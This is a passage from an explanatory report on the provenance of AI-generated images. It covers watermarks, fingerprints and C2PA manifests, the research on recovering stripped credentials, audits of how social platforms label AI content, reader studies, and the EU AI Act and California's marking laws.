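Kazempourradi and colleagues also watermarked the registered photographs with TrustMark and applied the same 35 changes. The watermark returned the right identifier for 62% of the altered copies, and the smaller DINOv2 model identified 61%. At least one of the two methods identified 69%.

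Combining the watermark and the fingerprint helps only a little because both usually succeed or fail on the same copies. The watermark did better on pictures with added noise, text or emoji, and the fingerprint did better on pictures with a meme layout, an added border or a five-degree rotation. Neither worked well on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshot templates or pictures pasted onto other photographs.

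The 69% is the share of altered copies for which at least one method gave the right answer. A working service could do worse, because the methods would sometimes give different answers and it would have to choose between them. The figure also weights every kind of change equally. The real recovery rate could be much higher if most copies online had only been compressed, or much lower if most were screenshots with other material around the picture.

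Using both methods can also cause a problem, because adding a watermark slightly changes the pixels and can therefore change the fingerprint. For 62.0% of the photographs, the ISCC fingerprint of the watermarked version no longer matched that of the original, compared with 0.3% for PDQ. The researchers suspect this is because ISCC first trims plain borders, and a faint watermark in a white background changes how much it trims.

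Fingerprinting works better when the fingerprint is computed from the version that will be published, after the watermark is added. When the registry instead held fingerprints of the unmarked originals, the share of altered copies that ISCC identified fell from 47% to 19%.

These results are relevant to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Since 2 December 2026, this requirement has applied to systems that were on the market before August. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the Act requires solutions to be reliable "as far as technically feasible" but doesn't specify a method or a minimum success rate.

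### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

A watermark can be useful even when a picture still has a manifest, because the watermark may lead to a different one. If Ben signed Ana's lighthouse as his own drawing but left the watermark in place, the watermark would still lead to the company's manifest, just as the search in C2PA's example of the civil unrest video led to the journalist's.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tested a simpler comparison that doesn't need a repository. The researchers generated 500 images with an AI model and watermarked them with PixelSeal. They then signed one set with manifests that disclosed the AI origin, and another set with manifests that recorded only an edit in a photo program. Every manifest had a valid signature, and every watermark was still detectable. The misleading manifests left out the field for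 AI generation but contained no explicit lie. The paper reports that the specification allows this omission.

The researchers submitted one of the images to the Content Credentials Verify website. The site identified it as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but presented it as edited by a person when it carried the misleading one. The site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer of the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves, but it didn't check the watermark.

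The proposed solution is to flag any picture that has an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. This check gave the right result in all 3,500 test cases, including compressed and cropped images and simulated screenshots.

Those conditions were easier than real ones. All the images had the same watermark, and the detector was given the exact 256 bits to look for. A browser would have to check for watermarks from many companies, some of which keep their detectors private. If it used a detector that sometimes finds watermarks in unmarked pictures, as TrustMark's does, it would also wrongly flag some honest signers. The experiment didn't include any genuine photographs.

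A contradiction also doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Suppose Ana's lighthouse has lost its manifest, and she opens it in an editing program, crops it and exports it. The program may correctly record the crop but not that the picture came from an AI generator. The watermark would then reveal the omission, but the new manifest wouldn't be a forgery. Editing programs could reduce such cases by checking for watermarks before they sign, as the paper suggests.

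If the watermark is gone, there is no contradiction. Ben could also add his own watermark and register a manifest that matches it, as an impostor does in another of C2PA's examples. C2PA expects the viewer to notice that the wrong person signed the manifest. Viewers might notice if they already knew the picture was Ana's, but otherwise they would have no reason to.

### When to trust a recovered manifest

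*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for Microsoft, sets out when software should rely on a recovered manifest. Microsoft helped found C2PA. The report covers pictures with a manifest, a watermark and a registered fingerprint that all refer to the same stored manifest.

The report lists 60 combinations of results that a validator could get from the three methods. Only 20 justify high confidence that the file is the one the signer produced and that the signed statements are unchanged. In 16 of these, the picture still has a valid manifest that matches it, so nothing needs to be recovered. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. The list doesn't show how often each combination occurs.

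Under these rules, a watermark can restore high confidence if a platform has removed the manifest and left the image data intact, but not if it has also compressed the image. Young and colleagues never give high confidence to a result that depends on a fingerprint, because different images can have the same fingerprint. They see fingerprints as a tool for investigators, who can examine each possible match by eye.

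Young and colleagues recommend that public validation tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that any weaker results look clearly different. This conflicts with how C2PA presents soft bindings. In one of C2PA's examples, an illustrator uses AI to make a picture of a monument in a flood, and someone posts a screenshot of it as news. A browser reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and tells the viewer that the picture is AI-generated. A screenshot can't match the original hash, so Young and colleagues would class the result as low-confidence.

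Their caution comes from what they call reversal attacks, which make real pictures look artificial or artificial ones look real. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can make a trivial change to it with an AI tool. The tool then accurately records that it edited the picture and adds its watermark. A validator that reads only the watermark may report that the photograph is AI-generated or modified, and the public may dismiss it as a fake.

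In the opposite attack, someone removes the manifest and watermark from an AI-generated picture and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. A validator can catch this if it has a record of the theft. If it still trusts the certificate, it can give the fake a high-confidence result. Young and colleagues are willing to vouch for the accuracy of statements that Microsoft signs on its own servers, but they consider signatures made on personal computers much less reliable because the computer's owner can alter the software.

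Hiding every weak result would protect people from some misleading labels, but it would also hide the right answer in cases like the flooded monument. Young and colleagues offer a better remedy for the first kind of attack. They suggest showing viewers a thumbnail of the earlier picture and marking the area that changed. A browser that recovered a manifest could similarly tell the friend that the picture resembles one from a particular company's image generator, show the two side by side, and explain that the match isn't exact. The friend could then spot a false match or an added shipwreck, though many people wouldn't look that closely.

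### Attackers, ordinary traffic and closed repositories

The 69% recovery rate applies to routine changes such as compression and cropping. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested deliberate attacks on fingerprints separately. An attacker who knew the method could stop any of the AI-based fingerprints from matching by making changes too slight to notice. The attacker could also make an unrelated picture match a registered one, most easily with the two copy-detection models at the top of the table. The researchers cite earlier work showing that determined attackers can remove watermarks. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

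Soft bindings are therefore much better at recovering manifests lost by accident than at stopping deliberate deception. Social media sites that routinely strip manifests and people who forward compressed copies aren't trying to defeat the watermark.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how often recovery would succeed in ordinary use. Its registry contained product photographs, many with white backgrounds, and its watermark tests used only 85 images. The results don't establish how many pictures on a real platform have a watermark, how people have altered them, or how many have a manifest in a repository that the viewer's software can search. Even a good method can't recover the manifest of a picture that fails any of these conditions.

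The registry was always available in the tests, but a real repository could close, as Nifty Gateway and Foundation did. In the list by Young and colleagues, if the repository has lost the manifest, confidence can be high only when the picture still has its own. A closure would not affect files with intact manifests, but the watermarks in stripped copies would no longer lead to a manifest.

A closed repository would be easier to replace than the server behind Nifty Gateway's older tokens, if someone had saved its contents. The signatures on the manifests would still be valid on a new server. TrustMark's watermark contains an identifier rather than a web address, so browsers or a directory service could send the same identifier to the new host without changing the pictures. But the new host would need the list that matches identifiers with manifests, and a company that had gone out of business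 might not have passed it on.

Moving a fingerprint registry to a new method is harder. Young and colleagues warn that when an operator replaces a method that has become inefficient or insecure, it may be unable to convert the old fingerprints. It would then have to compute new fingerprints from the pictures, which a repository that had stored only manifests would no longer have. Young and colleagues leave open whether manifests should be kept in one central collection or spread among many operators, and C2PA's interface doesn't specify who should pay to keep them.

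## What tests on platforms and with readers found

A viewer needs to recover a manifest only if someone attached one and a platform then removed it. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have tested how often this happens, mostly by uploading AI-generated pictures and videos and checking what viewers could see. There is less evidence about what people conclude from the labels they see. The European Union and California have passed laws requiring AI-generated images to be marked, and from January 2027 California will also restrict the removal of manifests.

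### What image generators attach

In early 2025 most image generators did not mark their output adequately. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used systems. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%) and adequate deepfake labels for human viewers in only four (8%). They counted a label as adequate only if it appeared inside the picture itself, because a note on the generator's website is lost when someone shares the picture.

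Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that providers often want to offer customers pictures with no sign of AI, which is a reason not to mark them. Large developers also have a reason to mark images, because AI models can get worse when trained on AI-generated material, and marks make that material easier to filter out.

The largest companies now do more. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of public documentation up to 1 October 2026, reports that OpenAI adds both a C2PA manifest and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes the same combination at Google. But when journalists tested Meta's image generator in March 2026, it wrote the AI label into an ordinary metadata field defined by the news standards body IPTC and apparently added no manifest.

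| Source of the picture | C2PA manifest | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Images | Yes | SynthID |
| Google's Gemini image models | Yes | SynthID |
| Meta AI | Apparently not in March 2026 | Meta says it adds one |
| Models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs that users can download | Depends on who runs the model | In some models |

OpenAI's use of Google's watermark makes checking easier, because one detector can cover both companies' pictures. Detectors have also become easier to access. In October 2025, neither company let the public use its detector. By July 2026, Google's detector had helped debunk a hoax photograph of a US senator in hospital, and OpenAI now runs a verification service.

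The table describes each company's usual practice, which can vary between its products. In October 2025, the developer version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added neither a manifest nor a visible watermark. A user who tested ordinary Sora downloads reported in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* that the files had a manifest only when downloaded without the visible watermark.

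Downloadable models are the hardest to cover. Someone who runs one at home uses no account or company server and controls the software, so they can switch off the step that adds a mark.

### One video on eight platforms

The best-known test of how platforms handle signed provenance is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI as the issuer and generative AI as the source, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings.

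All eight platforms removed the manifest. Only YouTube showed a notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

A platform makes two separate decisions here, whether to keep the manifest in the file and whether to tell viewers about it:

| | Viewers get a notice | Viewers get no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removes the manifest | YouTube | The other seven |
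| Platform keeps the manifest | None | None |

If a platform kept the manifest without displaying it, a suspicious viewer could still download the video and run it through a validator. YouTube's approach reaches more people, but they have to trust its label because they can't see who signed the original or check the signature. MetaMask users were similarly limited to seeing the tokens that OpenSea reported.

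Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. When a platform shows users nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it read the data or ignored it.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, all sit on C2PA's steering committee, so unfamiliarity with the standard doesn't explain these results. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised in 2024 to use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Meta and Pinterest had made such promises only for images, so the test didn't show them breaking a promise.

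### Two audits of AI labels

Indicator ran a much larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label pictures from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

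Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the label rates. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains many of the failures by identifying the kinds of metadata each platform seemed to read.

| Platform | Share labelled | What the platform seemed to read |
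|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's manifests, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA manifests |

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score, but LinkedIn missed Meta's pictures and Pinterest missed Google's. Each recognised the output of the other two companies, which would give about 67% if each of the three companies supplied a third of the sample. If Ana had made her lighthouse with Google's generator, LinkedIn would probably have labelled it and Pinterest would not. If she had used Meta's, the results would probably have been reversed.

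Pinterest could read C2PA manifests but still missed Google's pictures. OpenAI and Google used different versions of the specification, and IPTC found that Pinterest's software couldn't interpret Google's more complex statements. So the inconsistency security researchers found among validators also affects what ordinary viewers see.

IPTC recommends that generators write the label in both the signed metadata and the ordinary metadata field, so that more platforms will find it. This takes little work and would probably raise the label rates quickly. But the ordinary field has no signature. Ben could delete the label from an AI-generated picture, or add it to a genuine photograph that he wanted people to dismiss. If a platform treats both kinds of metadata alike, its viewers can't tell which labels are signed.

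Every platform except Instagram improved between October and March, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two audits used different mixes of tools. On 27 May 2026, after the audits, YouTube introduced more prominent notices and began automatically labelling videos it detects as synthetic when the uploader hasn't disclosed this. Automatic labelling could catch synthetic videos that have lost their manifests, but it can also mislabel genuine ones.

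### How far these counts can be trusted

The newspaper's test used one video, so it can't establish a rate. But one upload is still fairly good evidence of what a platform did to similar videos that month, because the same upload software normally processes every file of a given type. It is weaker evidence about images, which may go through different software, and about other ways of uploading, since Indicator found that the device used could affect whether a platform added a label.

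For the same reason, larger samples are less precise than they look. Pictures from the same generator mostly succeed or fail together, so the 95% confidence interval around Instagram's 14% is wider than the range of about 9% to 22% that 105 independent images would give. If Instagram started reading C2PA manifests, its score could jump. If the auditors had used more pictures from OpenAI and fewer from Meta, LinkedIn's score would have been higher with the same software.

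The auditors also chose generators whose companies had promised to mark their output. Pictures from generators that don't mark their output have no metadata for a platform to read, so the rates for all AI-generated pictures are probably lower.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, avoided this problem by searching TikTok and Instagram for AI images that other people had posted. About half of those it found on TikTok had a label. The top results on Instagram included only 13 such posts, of which three (23%) had a label, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 54%. Unlike in the upload tests, the researchers had to judge which pictures were AI-generated, and they would have missed the most convincing ones.

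The label rates from Indicator and AI Forensics don't measure whether platforms remove manifests. LinkedIn could label every picture correctly and still strip the manifest from every file. Of these tests, only the newspaper's checked both labeling and manifest removal.

### What readers conclude from a label

The Washington Post mentions research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. However, "AI-generated" and "fake" do not mean the same thing. For example, a manifest may record that someone used AI to remove a passer-by from a genuine photograph.

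*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 595 people in the United States and Britain saw social media posts with provenance information. The information often made participants doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that a picture combined several images. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest pictures. The researchers concluded that people confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

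This second result matters because pictures shared in good faith often end up with invalid manifests, for instance after an app recompresses them. C2PA's rule that applications should hide the contents of a failed manifest should prevent some of this undeserved distrust.

The experiment probably overstates how much provenance information influences people in daily use. It showed participants the information directly, whereas viewers in the eight-platform test had to click to see YouTube's notice. AI Forensics found that users' own disclosures on TikTok were often hidden in long lists of hashtags.

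A correct AI label also doesn't stop a picture or video from misleading people. Wu and colleagues describe a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China, that never happened. The publisher had labelled it as AI-generated, but the authorities still detained him for spreading a false emergency report.

Missing labels could mislead more people than labels do, because most pictures have none. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform never labels a genuine one by mistake. The March 2026 label rates would then have these effects:

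| Share of AI pictures that the platform labels | Chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 14%, as on Instagram | 18% |
| 67%, as on LinkedIn and Pinterest | 8% |

A viewer on Instagram could infer almost nothing from a missing label. On LinkedIn, a missing label would be limited evidence that a picture wasn't AI-generated, and weaker evidence if many of the pictures came from generators that don't mark their output. A viewer who had seen several correct labels might reasonably but wrongly assume that the platform labels every AI-generated picture. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at the Bauhaus University in Weimar, told Indicator that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust online.

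People have trouble identifying synthetic images by eye when a label is missing. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which participants did little better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones. Expertise helps somewhat. In a study of 17 radiologists, 41% noticed without prompting that some X-rays were AI-generated. After the researchers told them the set included synthetic images, they classified 75% of the images correctly.

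Buyers who took a token for the artwork also read a narrow record as a broader guarantee. Mell and Yaga did not measure how common this mistake was, and the survey in the Bored Ape lawsuit dealt with confusion between two sets of tokens. There is therefore no good basis for saying that viewers misread manifests more or less often than buyers misread NFTs.

### The duty to mark AI-generated images

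The relevant laws took effect in stages:

| Date | What began or will begin |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | China's labelling rules for AI generators and platforms |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's marking duty for new AI systems, and California's duties for AI providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU's marking duty for systems already on the market |
| 1 January 2027 | California's duties for large platforms and for sites that offer AI models for download |
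| 1 January 2028 | California's duties for makers of cameras and phones |

In the legal texts, the start date is 2 August for both the EU duties and California's law. Rijsbosch and colleagues date the EU duties to 1 August 2026, and *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, is also a day early.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to mark images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form that lets software detect that they are artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to disclose deepfakes to viewers. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

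According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the marking duty covers finished systems, such as apps and websites, but not the models inside them. It therefore applies to a company that builds an app on a model, even if the app is free and open source, but not to a developer who only publishes the model for others to download.

The duty was originally due to apply to every system from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave providers of existing systems until 2 December. Its stated reason was to let them adapt "without disrupting the market". The published audits all predate that deadline, so they can't show who is complying with it.

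Article 50 doesn't address platforms that only distribute other people's pictures. If Ana's generator marks her lighthouse picture properly and a social media site then strips the manifest, neither the generator's owner nor the site has broken this rule. The watermark may survive, which is one reason for requiring more than metadata.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives more detail on how to comply with the Act. The code is voluntary and adds no new obligations, but it gives companies that sign it a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026.

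The code calls for providers to mark images with both digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. Fingerprinting is optional. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the code combines techniques because no single one is currently enough to comply.

The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) argues that no other technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. That claim may be too strong, since Fox Verify, for example, has its own signed format. C2PA is still the obvious choice for a company that wants platforms to read its records.

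The code does less for watermarks. An earlier draft would have required a watermark that the public could read, but the law firm Freshfields reports that the final version softened that requirement. A browser may therefore still be unable to check some companies' watermarks without those companies' cooperation.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories to the section for providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Adobe, Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI are not on the Commission's list, but they are still subject to the Act and may mark their pictures anyway. Adobe's Photoshop, for example, has supported Content Credentials for years.

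Meta's decision to sign the code could make the most difference, because the unsigned field it used in March would not meet the code's requirement for signed metadata. Meta signed with some reluctance. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) quotes Meta's warning that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people". The concern is reasonable, but it applies to labels that viewers see, not to hidden marks in the file.

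### California's limits on stripping

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025 with AB 853, which delayed the start and added duties for platforms. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) summarises the duties that have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. The Act calls the visible notice a "manifest" disclosure, which is unrelated to C2PA's manifests.

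Detection tools may be the weakest part so far. On 12 August 2026, ten days after the duties began, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one.

The platform duties begin on 1 January 2027. They cover social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. The text of the bill, in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), requires each platform to:

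- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body;
- tell users clearly whether such data is available and which AI system or device made the content;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link;
- avoid knowingly stripping the data or its digital signature, "to the extent technically feasible".

If these rules had applied in October 2025, the seven platforms that removed the manifest and showed no notice would have had trouble defending themselves. YouTube's hidden notice might not have been enough either, because it didn't name Sora or let viewers inspect the manifest.

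From the same date, the Act also bars sites that offer AI models for download from knowingly providing any that don't add the required disclosures. This could make such models harder to find, but it won't affect copies people already have or stop users from changing the software.

Only public authorities can sue, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. If a court treated a platform's failure as one violation a day, a full year would cost about $1.8 million, which is very little for a company the size of Meta. The penalty would be far larger if each stripped picture counted as a separate violation, and the text is ambiguous on this point.

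Platforms could also comply with the ban on stripping manifests but still leave them unusable. Most platforms recompress uploaded pictures to save space and bandwidth. A platform that copied the old manifest into the smaller file wouldn't have stripped anything, but the file would fail validation, as the recompressed copy of Ana's lighthouse did. Signing a new manifest for the compressed picture would solve the problem, but AB 853 doesn't explicitly require platforms to do this.
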